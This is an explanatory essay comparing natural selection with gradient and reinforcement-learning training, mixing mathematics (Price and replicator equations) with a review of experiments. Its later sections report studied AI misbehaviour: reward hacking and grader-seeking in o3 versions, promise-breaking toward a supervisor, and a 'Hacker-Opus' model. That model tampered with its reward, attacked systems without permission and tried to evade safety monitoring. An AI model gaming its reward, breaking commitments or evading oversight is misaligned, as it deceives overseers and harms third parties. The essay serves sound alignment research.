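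By the end, TekhneMakre had dropped the word "misaligned", having concluded that evolution has no preferences about the future that anyone could be misaligned with. TekhneMakre kept a narrower claim called selection-misalignment, in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that plans and strives for another. This claim avoids most of the dispute about what evolution is for.

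Cannell also limited his argument. He thinks that large populations protect against failure, because a population can do well by a standard that nearly all of its members ignore, and that this protection would disappear if a single AI suddenly took over the world. He compares this with one medieval person conquering the world by magic, which he thinks would have a 50 to 90 percent chance of still being good for human genetic fitness. He regards the remaining chance of failure as a very high risk.

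### Contraception and continuing selection

Selection still acts on humans. People who want large families leave more descendants, and if their children inherit the wish, it will become more common. Suppose 1 percent of a population has enough surviving children to double in every generation, while the rest shrinks by a fifth. The small group's size relative to the rest then grows 2.5-fold per generation, and the group makes up about half of the population after five generations. This assumes that every child grows up to have as many children as its parents did. If half of the group's children adopt the majority's habits instead, the group's share never rises above one in six.

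Commenters on Cannell's essay disagreed about which case is more realistic. Some expected high-fertility groups to eventually make up most of the population. Others thought the differences in fertility were mostly cultural, and that these groups would also have smaller families as they became richer. Continuing selection might bring human wishes closer to genetic success, but that doesn't excuse the present gap. Selection would close it by replacing people who don't care about fitness with people who do, without changing what any individual wants.

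The history of contraception complicates both sides' arguments. Cannell notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many societies knew of herbal methods. If effective contraception is old, humans have multiplied despite it, which supports Cannell but weakens the explanation that selection has had no time to respond. If only modern methods work well, that explanation is stronger, but so is Yudkowsky's point that our goals diverged from fitness late and fast. Sotala's comparison with infanticide doesn't settle the matter, because infanticide comes after a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy and is therefore a very poor substitute for avoiding one.

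### How the verdict depends on the target

| Supposed target | Up to the start of farming | Today | If people get the future they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share of the next generation's genes | Mostly served, since drives and fitness went together | Missed by most people who could have more descendants | Probably missed, and missed completely if people give up DNA |
| More humans | Modest success, with a few million people | Enormous success, with more than 8 billion | Unclear: low birth rates would shrink the population, and settling other planets could enlarge it |
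| The drives our ancestors had | Served by definition | Mostly kept, although foods and technologies can satisfy them without their old benefits | Unclear, because people might also choose to alter the drives |

Soares's argument relies on the first row, and Cannell and Sotala answer with the second and third. All three can be right about their own row. The first is the closest match to a training objective, because it describes what made one variant spread at the expense of another, just as reward determines which of a model's outputs become more likely. Cannell's row is more relevant to whether the world as a whole will turn out well after many systems have been released. The third row can't show a failure in our ancestors, because their own drives define the target, so its only evidence comes from what happened later.

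Even the first row is less definite than it looks. *But, do you really fundamentally care that your kids have genomes?*, a reply to Soares, points out that our ancestors' history fits selection for copies of DNA and selection for copies of the information in DNA equally well. Until very recently, nothing could have separated the two. If people one day stored their genomes in computers and copied them there by the trillion, they would have failed completely by the first standard but succeeded beyond anything in nature by the second.

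## Is gradient training a form of selection?

Natural selection needs a population whose members leave different numbers of copies. A training run usually has a single network, and gradient descent changes that network directly instead of breeding variants and keeping the best. Separate AI systems may compete and leave copies, but that happens outside the training run. Pope's case against the evolution analogy relies on this difference. Yet Soubki and colleagues described mathematically how a language model's behaviour changes between updates and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection.

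If training and selection obey the same mathematics, as current in a wire and fluid in a pipe do, any result derived from that mathematics holds for both. So it matters which equations they share and how much follows from them.

### A population of answers

Selection needs a population, and Soubki and colleagues use the model's possible answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A gradient update makes some answers more likely and others less likely, much as a hard winter changes the proportions of long-legged and short-legged wolves.

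Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ comes up and the model responds with $y$. Let $s(x,y)$ be a score for some trait, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is

$$T=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,s(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[s]$$

An update changes the probabilities to $P'$. The weight of an answer is the ratio $\omega=P'/P$, so an answer with a weight of 1.2 has become 20 percent more likely. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, which means that the average weight, counting each answer by its old probability, is exactly 1. The change in the trait is therefore

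$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with high scores tend to have high weights, negative if they tend to have low ones, and zero if scores and weights are unrelated. The derivation assumes only that the update gives no probability to an answer that had none before.

Sometimes the score of an answer changes as well, by an amount $\Delta s$. The full Price equation has a second term for this:

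$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the other term the transmission term. If tall plants leave more seedlings, selection raises the average height of the next generation. If a drought then stunts every seedling by two centimetres, the transmission term is minus two centimetres. For a trait that can be read off an answer's text, such as flattery, the transmission term is zero, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

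Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, two of them correct. An update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8. The reward depends only on correctness, but some answers also open with a compliment and some contain a joke.

| Answer | Correct | Probability before | Weight | Probability after | Compliment | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
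| A | Yes | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| D | No | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The frequency of compliments rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The covariance gives the same increase, since $0.25\times1.2-1\times0.25=0.05$. Jokes stay at 0.50, because one of the answers with a joke gained exactly what the other lost. If the updates continue until the model gives only correct answers, and A and B stay equally likely, compliments level off at 0.50, because the remaining answers no longer differ in correctness.

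### Traits that the reward doesn't mention

Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when training increases or decreases a trait that the reward does not target but that occurs alongside rewarded outputs. They compare it with an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

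Their other biological example is less apt. Breeding male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. In 1982 Malte Andersson glued extra length onto some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully. But if females respond to the length itself, selection favours long tails directly, not through hitchhiking.

The simplest test of this effect used a model that was just a table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward, and the experimenters could make this trait more common among good answers or among bad ones. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second, though the reward rule was the same in both. If none of the possible answers had the trait, it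 could not spread.

The Price equation was bound to match these curves almost perfectly, because it is true by algebra and with a table one can calculate every term exactly. The experiment's only empirical finding is that a trait's correlation with quality determined the direction in which the trait changed.

The experiment on a real language model is more informative. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic such as $(36+22)\times6$, with four options. Except in a comparison group, each prompt included a suggestion from another person, for example that the answer was D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds, and each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update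 and eight answers per question.

They then gave the models 512 questions with suggestions that were always wrong. To separate the suggestions' influence from ordinary mistakes, they asked each question with two different wrong suggestions and measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no suggestions, showed almost no such tendency. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, so agreeing with it is uncorrelated with being right. At 50 percent, agreeing is right twice as often as guessing. Nobody tested accuracies between 25 and 50 percent, so the results don't show how small an advantage would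 be enough to produce the tendency.

This is the same failure as in the maze with the red doors, but in a language model. The training objective was the intended one, and agreeing with the suggestion was a proxy for being correct. Once the suggestions were always wrong, the model kept agreeing with them at the expense of correctness. The size of the effect probably depends on how bad the model initially was at arithmetic. If it had already solved every problem correctly, all its answers would have earned the same reward, so agreement could not have correlated with reward.

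### Traits inside the network

A developer might care more about what goes on inside a model than about what it writes, so Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of another small model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while they trained it on school-level word problems. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate patterns. They followed 15 of the 32,768 features. At the start, five were positively correlated with reward, five were negatively correlated with it and five were unrelated to it.

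Over 20 updates, features positively correlated with reward generally became more active, negatively correlated features became less active, and unrelated features changed little. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The changes calculated with the Price equation for each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

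They removed the transmission term by measuring features at the network's twelfth layer and training only the later layers. A given answer therefore always produced the same activity at the layer they measured, so a feature could rise only if the model changed which answers it wrote. This limits the result, because training couldn't change how the network represented anything at that layer.

In ordinary training every layer changes, and the pattern that represents a concept may drift. The transmission term is then no longer zero, and a fixed measuring tool may stop measuring that concept. Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for a "misaligned concept" inside a model, in case the model conceals it in what it writes. That use requires the transmission term, which their experiment removed.

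They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. In the example above, a penalty for compliments would give answer B a higher reward than answer A. This only helps with traits that somebody has thought of and can score, and hitchhiking is most worrying for the other traits.

### The replicator equation

The Price equation takes the weights as given. Another equation from evolutionary theory specifies what they are. If a population contains several types, and type $i$ has share $p_i$ and fitness $f_i$, the replicator equation is

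$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the population's average fitness. A type with a 10 percent share and a fitness 0.2 above average grows by 0.02 per unit of time. If you multiply both sides by a trait score and add up over all the types, the right-hand side becomes the covariance of fitness with the trait. So the replicator equation contains Price's selection term, but it also makes a claim that could be false, namely that fitness alone determines who gains.

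Reinforcement learning can produce exactly this equation. Take a model that is a table, with an adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each answer, and let the probability of answer $i$ be

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

This rule, called softmax, turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Let $r_i$ be the reward for answer $i$ and $J$ the average reward. A method called the natural policy gradient judges the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how far it moves the parameters. It raises $\theta_i$ at the rate $r_i-J$, and the probabilities then follow

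$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. Soubki and colleagues note that Raab, de Alfaro and Liu connected the two in 2022.

The ordinary policy gradient behaves differently because it raises $\theta_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(r_i-J)$. The extra factor of $\pi_i$ appears because a model is rewarded only for answers it produces, so it is rarely rewarded for a rare answer. The probability of a rare answer also moves little when $\theta_i$ changes, which puts it at a further disadvantage.

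Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.01 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.99. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.01.

- Under the natural gradient, the right answer grows at a rate of $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$.
- Under the ordinary gradient, $\theta$ rises by 0.0099 for the right answer and falls by 0.0099 for the wrong one. The right answer grows at a rate of $0.01\times0.99\times0.0198$, or about 0.0002.

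When the right answer starts at 1 percent probability, the ordinary gradient initially raises that probability about 50 times more slowly than the natural gradient does. Getting from 1 percent to 50 percent takes 4.6 units of time under the natural gradient and 54 under the ordinary one. If the right answer starts at 0.1 percent, the initial difference in speed is about 500-fold. Real training is also less smooth than these equations. If a model writes eight answers to a prompt, an answer with 1 percent probability will be among them only about 8 percent of the time. Otherwise, all eight answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

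The two methods can differ on whether an answer gains or loses probability. Suppose one correct answer is common, another is rare, and the rest of the probability is on a wrong answer.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, natural gradient | Rate of change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.8 | 1 | +0.080 | +0.019 |
| Rare and correct | 0.1 | 1 | +0.010 | −0.005 |
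| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.015 |

Under the replicator equation, two equally fit types keep the same ratio. Under the ordinary gradient, a common answer gains probability faster than an equally good rare one, and eventually the rare one loses probability. With the same rewards, a trait found only in the rare correct answer would therefore rise under the replicator equation but eventually fall under the ordinary gradient, although the Price equation holds for both.

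A model's state before reinforcement learning therefore matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a small mathematical model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like" equations for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In these equations, a correct answer can become less likely if the model's way of reaching it is less general than others.

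The methods developers use are closer to the ordinary gradient. Soubki and colleagues also used a version of it in their table-based model, with eight sampled answers per prompt. So the exact link with the replicator equation holds for a different method, applied to a table, in the limit of very small steps.

### Varied training and general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report checking it across several training set-ups. They want such measurements to replace the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject.

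*Physics of RL*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer runs 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten training environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment improves from 100 updates. A general strategy, such as reward-seeking, might carry half of what it learns in one environment over to all the others, so in any given environment it benefits from the equivalent of $100+\tfrac12\times900=550$ updates. With a hundred environments and the same 1,000 updates, the narrow skill gets 10 updates and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 505. The general strategy's advantage grows from 5.5 to 1 to about 50 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model from 2019, in which a fixed budget of optimisation has to cover many kinds of task, favours general search for much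 the same reason.

*Physics of RL* works this out with a more detailed model. It sorts a model's outputs into those that reason about the reward and those that don't. The average reward in one environment is then

$$R=p\,r+(1-p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $r$ is what it earns on average when it does, and $l$ is what it earns when it relies on skills local to that environment.

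In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as $r$ is higher than $l$. But while $p$ is tiny, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. If $p$ is 0.001, the model uses the local skill 999 times for each time it reasons about reward. So $l$ may reach $r$ before reward-seeking has spread, and training then no longer favours reward-seeking. The result depends on the initial gap between $r$ and $l$ and on how fast each skill improves with practice.

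Training in more environments favors reward-seeking if reasoning about reward transfers between them and local skills don't. Reward-seeking needs more environments to win when its starting probability is lower. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the minimum number of environments is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the number needed by about the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another gave the same general picture. Developers who try to prevent reward-seeking by making it very rare at the start may therefore fail, since enough variety in training could overcome any such rarity.

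The essay warns against taking the details of its mathematical model seriously. The equations assume that every output is either reward-seeking or not, that the benefits of different environments add together, and that improving a local skill does not help a model that reasons about reward. The essay recommends building small language models to measure the gap, the speed of learning and the transfer, and then checking whether the equations fit the measurements.

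A commenter raised the more basic difficulty that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every strategy that transfers, and the mathematics doesn't single out a dangerous one. Whether the model becomes reward-seeking depends on the grader and on what else the model could learn that works equally widely, such as careful reasoning or following instructions. If a grader rewards exactly what the developer wanted, reasoning about the grader has no obvious advantage over doing the task.

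The argument doesn't depend on any facts about how humans evolved, and evidence against it would have to come from trained models.

### Frank's common law

Steven Frank claims more than a shared equation for average traits. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Entropy*, he uses the Price equation to argue that natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and most other learning methods follow a single law:

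$$\Delta\theta=Mf+b+\xi$$

The variable $\theta$ is whatever is changing, such as a network's parameters or a population's average traits. The force $f$ is the slope of performance, which gives the direction of improvement. The metric $M$ determines how far a given force moves $\theta$ in each direction. The bias $b$ covers influences such as momentum, which carries over change from earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise.

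The law is useful mainly because it shows where two processes differ. In plain gradient descent, $M$ is the learning rate, which is the same for every parameter, whereas in a breeding population it is a table of how much inherited traits vary and how they vary together.

Take two fox traits, tameness and ear floppiness, and suppose that a breeder selects only for tameness. The force is 1 for tameness and 0 for ears. If the inherited variance of each trait is 0.1 and the covariance between them is 0.05, then

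$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.05\\0.05&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

and ears become floppier by half as much as the foxes become tamer. With gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the same force would move the first parameter by 0.1 and leave the second alone. So the foxes' ears changed through a part of the law that plain gradient descent doesn't have. Hitchhiking in a neural network has to happen in another way. A single parameter affects many outputs, so changing it for the sake of one behaviour also changes others.

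The metric also matters when there is no variation. If no fox in a population carries a gene for longer legs, the population can't respond to selection for longer legs until a mutation supplies one. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every parameter and adjusts them all, so it doesn't need a variant that already does better.

Since the metric $M$ can be nearly anything, the law can describe both processes even if they behave differently. It gives biologists and engineers a common notation and helps explain why conclusions about one process may fail for the other. Applying a conclusion about one process to the other would require showing that the conclusion doesn't depend on $M$, or that $M$ is similar in both.

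### What an identity can constrain

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning into three strengths, which are also useful for grading the links between gradient training and selection. A definitional identity is one thing under two names, so "nothing is proved and nothing can fail". An exact reduction rests on a theorem that carries solutions from one model to the other. A structural analogy shares only a form and breaks down under conditions one can specify.

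By this standard, the Price equation is an identity. The replicator equation's link to the natural gradient is an exact reduction for tabular models, but its link to the way developers actually train language models is a structural analogy. The Price equation is the strongest correspondence of the three and the least informative, because it also describes changes that nobody would call evolution. If young people leave a town, for example, the average age of its residents rises by exactly the covariance between age and the weights the equation gives residents. The fact that AI training obeys the Price equation therefore can't show that training is a form of selection in any interesting sense.

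Biologists have made this complaint about their own subject. In 2005 van Veelen argued that many results people "derive" with the Price equation don't answer the questions they seem to answer, because those questions need a model of how the population works. The equation splits the change in a population into two parts, but it doesn't explain why some variants did better.

Another common complaint is that the equation covers only one step. To calculate the next change you need the new covariance, which the equation doesn't supply. Frank has replied that any method can look ahead only as far as its inputs allow, so this is no fault of the equation. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it still leaves the equation unable to predict later steps on its own. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe their own work as an accounting mechanism, and say that forecasting would require an extra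 assumption about how the weights and traits at one step determine those at the next.

In their experiments, they calculated each weight by running the same answer through the model before and after the update. The weights therefore already included the update's effects on questions outside the training data, so the equation never had to predict those effects.

The test with wrong suggestions, for example, had 512 questions on which agreeing with the suggestion was never correct. If you applied the replicator equation to those questions alone, with correctness as fitness, agreement would die out. Instead, it spread until the models almost always agreed. This happened because the updates came from other questions, where agreement was rewarded, and the same parameters produce the answers to both.

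For small steps of plain gradient training, one can write down how the influence travels. The change in the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx\epsilon\sum_{x',y'}A(x',y')\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where the sum runs over the training answers, $A$ is how much better than its group each one scored, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. The product at the end measures overlap. It is large and positive if the parameter changes that would make $y'$ more likely would also make $y$ more likely. In a table, the overlap between answers to different prompts is zero, so training on one prompt never affects another. In a neural network it usually isn't zero, and it depends on how the network has organised what it learned earlier.

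The replicator equation has no counterpart to these overlaps. The dispute about AI goals concerns them because whether a system ends up with the intended goal or a proxy depends on how its training generalizes to new situations.

The Price equation holds for all the models described here, but nobody could have used it to predict which would become malicious. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two cases. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it also began to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that taught it to cheat. It cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless it was told in the prompt that somebody would grade the answer. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports something similar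 for two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They learned to cheat on coding tasks and also cheated on quite different ones, but showed essentially no bad behaviour on tests of character.

The equation rules out the claim that a correctly specified reward can change only what it specifies. It also rules out the claim that an output trait can spread even if the answers that show it become no more likely on average. A theory of training that predicts more flattery therefore has to explain which flattering answers gain probability and why. This is a real but mild constraint, and it comes from the algebra of averages, so it doesn't depend on any facts about biological evolution.

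To constrain theory more, an equation would have to fix the weights in advance, and people have begun to try this. *Physics of RL* gives equations that resemble the replicator equation but add terms for how far learning in one environment carries over to another. Unlike the Price equation, these equations make forecasts that can turn out wrong. Experimenters would first have to measure that transfer in trained models, and the resemblance to the replicator equation is no reason to expect the forecasts to be right.

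## Do trained systems behave as the analogy predicts?

The equations that training shares with natural selection don't determine how rewards in one situation affect behaviour in another. Experimenters can find out by training a system in one situation and testing it in another. The argument from evolution implies four predictions. Trained systems should learn proxies for the training objective, and those proxies should diverge from it under distribution shift. Training should also produce inner optimisers that search for ways to reach their own goals, and the gap between those goals and the training objective should widen as systems become more capable.

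A language model learns concepts such as honesty in pretraining, before anyone rewards it. The main rival view is that training the model to be honest in a few settings may therefore bring out a concept it already has, and the model may then be honest in every setting.

A third, more ordinary account is that any system that learns from limited data sometimes picks up a pattern that holds in those data but fails elsewhere. For example, a program may learn to identify dogs by the snow in the picture. If this account predicts a finding just as well as the analogy does, the finding gives the analogy no special support.

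| Prediction from evolution | Prediction if values from human text generalise broadly | Does the plain account predict it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems learn proxies | They mostly learn the intended value, because they already have the concept | Yes |
| Proxies come apart from the objective in new situations | Good behaviour carries over to new situations | Yes, though the new behaviour might be mere confusion |
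| Inner optimisers form | They may form, but they pursue roughly human goals | No |
| The gap widens with ability | The gap narrows, because abler models understand values better | No, it could go either way |

### Coins and mazes

The red-door problem has a real counterpart in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, and the agent ran skilfully to the end without collecting it. The introduction to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites this case alongside a 2018 program that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. That program never acts and has no goals, but it made much the same mistake. CoinRun therefore confirmed that a correct reward can leave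 a proxy in place, which the plain account also predicted.

Like humans, the CoinRun agent stayed competent. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation still acts skilfully but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied it with small agents in mazes. An agent earned 1 for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. Agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for 3 million more. This made 108 training sequences. Another 190 sequences included mazes with a distractor, an object that earned nothing.

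They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that the agent had never had as a goal. The 24 objects made 276 pairs, and each agent attempted each pair 100 times.

Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. If an agent prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, it should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. They calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object was chosen more often 89.73 percent of the time, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects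 they had never trained on.

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. Their model assigns a value to each feature, such as red or cross. Training on an object raises the values of its features until they sum to a fixed level. In a simplified version, every feature is learned equally fast, all values start at zero and the level is 4. An agent that trains on a red cross ends up with 2 for red and 2 for cross. If it then trains on a black cross, that object's features already sum to 2, so black and cross each gain only 1.

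| Feature | After a red cross | After a red cross, then a black cross | After a black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Red keeps its value although training no longer rewards it. Cross becomes more valuable, and black ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. If this agent had to choose between a red ring and a black ring, it would take the red one about $e^{2-1}\approx2.7$ times as often, even though its most recent training rewarded black. Brown and Young found all three effects in their real agents. Their full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

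This bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that crude early drives survive later training. Early goals did survive in the mazes, but a version of the model that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young also took their idea from the psychology of associative learning, which studies how individual animals learn. If their success favours either comparison, it favours the comparison with learning within a lifetime, not the one with natural selection.

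The experiment used one kind of network and one training run per sequence. It also can't test the rival view, because these agents weren't trained on text.

### Planning inside a network

The 2019 theory of inner optimisers depends on gradient descent being able to build a search procedure through small improvements, and evolution was the main reason to think it could. Work on the puzzle game Sokoban has since provided more direct evidence. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning. They didn't build in any search, but the network solved more levels when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move.

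Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, later studied a network of this type and could predict from its internal activity which way it would push the boxes. When they altered this internal plan, the network's moves changed too. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that parts of such a network extend possible paths forwards and backwards and drop the less promising ones, as a conventional search program does. The resemblance is incomplete, because the network works on each box separately.

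This is good evidence for the third prediction, and the plain account gives no reason to expect it. It also makes evolution less important, because a trained network can now serve as an example of step-by-step improvement producing search. But the Sokoban network was searching for ways to get boxes onto the marked squares, which is what the training rewarded. The X-ray program learned a wrong pattern but did not search, so neither system is an example of the dangerous case, in which the same system searches and has a wrong goal.

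### Models that aim at the grader

Language models do much of their planning in words, and these plans sometimes concern the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of these versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

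The harder problem is that an honest model and a reward-seeker behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. Soares raised this difficulty when he argued that good behaviour from present models fits both hopeful and pessimistic theories. Højmark and colleagues avoided it by changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style.
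2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it came to treat the claims as true. The documents describe what each party wants and not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences are swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

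If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants it, leadership doesn't})-R(\text{leadership wants it, grader doesn't})$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to mention both parties, because in early trials that mentioned only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The team then checked the method on models it had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party but had trouble with the model trained to please users.

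On average across 14 kinds of coding task, o3 versions from later in training sided more strongly with the grader. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. This makes it less likely that the increase came only from later versions being better at absorbing documents.

In the higher-stakes experiment on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

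| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested only that case would have concluded that training had improved the model.

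The result is stronger evidence than CoinRun that training can leave a capable system with the wrong aim. But the late o3 version had moved closer to the reward itself, as if humans had started to care only about their genetic fitness. Someone relying only on the story of sugar and condoms would have looked for the opposite failure.

The finding may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kinds of task, to pick up the habit. Olmo models do not seem immune to bad training, however. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), a UK AI Security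 Institute experiment with flawed tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model became one of the most misaligned. The two Olmo results are compatible if the outcome depends on the quality of the tasks.

### Cheating that stays in graded tasks

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers don't work hard to remove flawed training tasks. They took a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models and trained it on 80 sets of tasks that they knew a model could pass by cheating. The resulting version of Claude, which they call Hacker-Opus, cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot. In simulations it also attacked computer systems without permission, including some it had described as real and belonging to outsiders. It tampered with its own reward and tried to get round safety monitoring. The version from before this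 training never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misconduct could not earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task. They say ordinary tests would hardly have revealed a problem.

The evolutionary analogy leads people to picture a system with one stable wrong goal. Such a system should pursue that goal everywhere, even when its behavior isn't being scored, just as hunger persists whether or not anyone is keeping score. Hacker-Opus is more like a person who cheats on every exam but is otherwise decent. That pattern also fits badly with the simplest version of the rival view, that training reveals one general character, good or bad.

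Other experiments support that version. Astral Codex Ten describes a follow-up to Owain Evans's work on insecure code, in which researchers trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, found the insecure-code result encouraging. If training on a little bad behaviour can bring out a whole bad character from the text the model learned from, then training on a little good behaviour might bring out a good one.

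The explanation attached to a behaviour in training seems to affect how far it spreads. A model could learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned when the user said the code was for a computer security class. Anthropic found a similar effect in 2025 with a model that began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors at the same point that it learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, telling the model in training that cheating was acceptable removed this wider misconduct, though the model still learned to cheat. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because animals aren't given a reason why a behaviour is rewarded.

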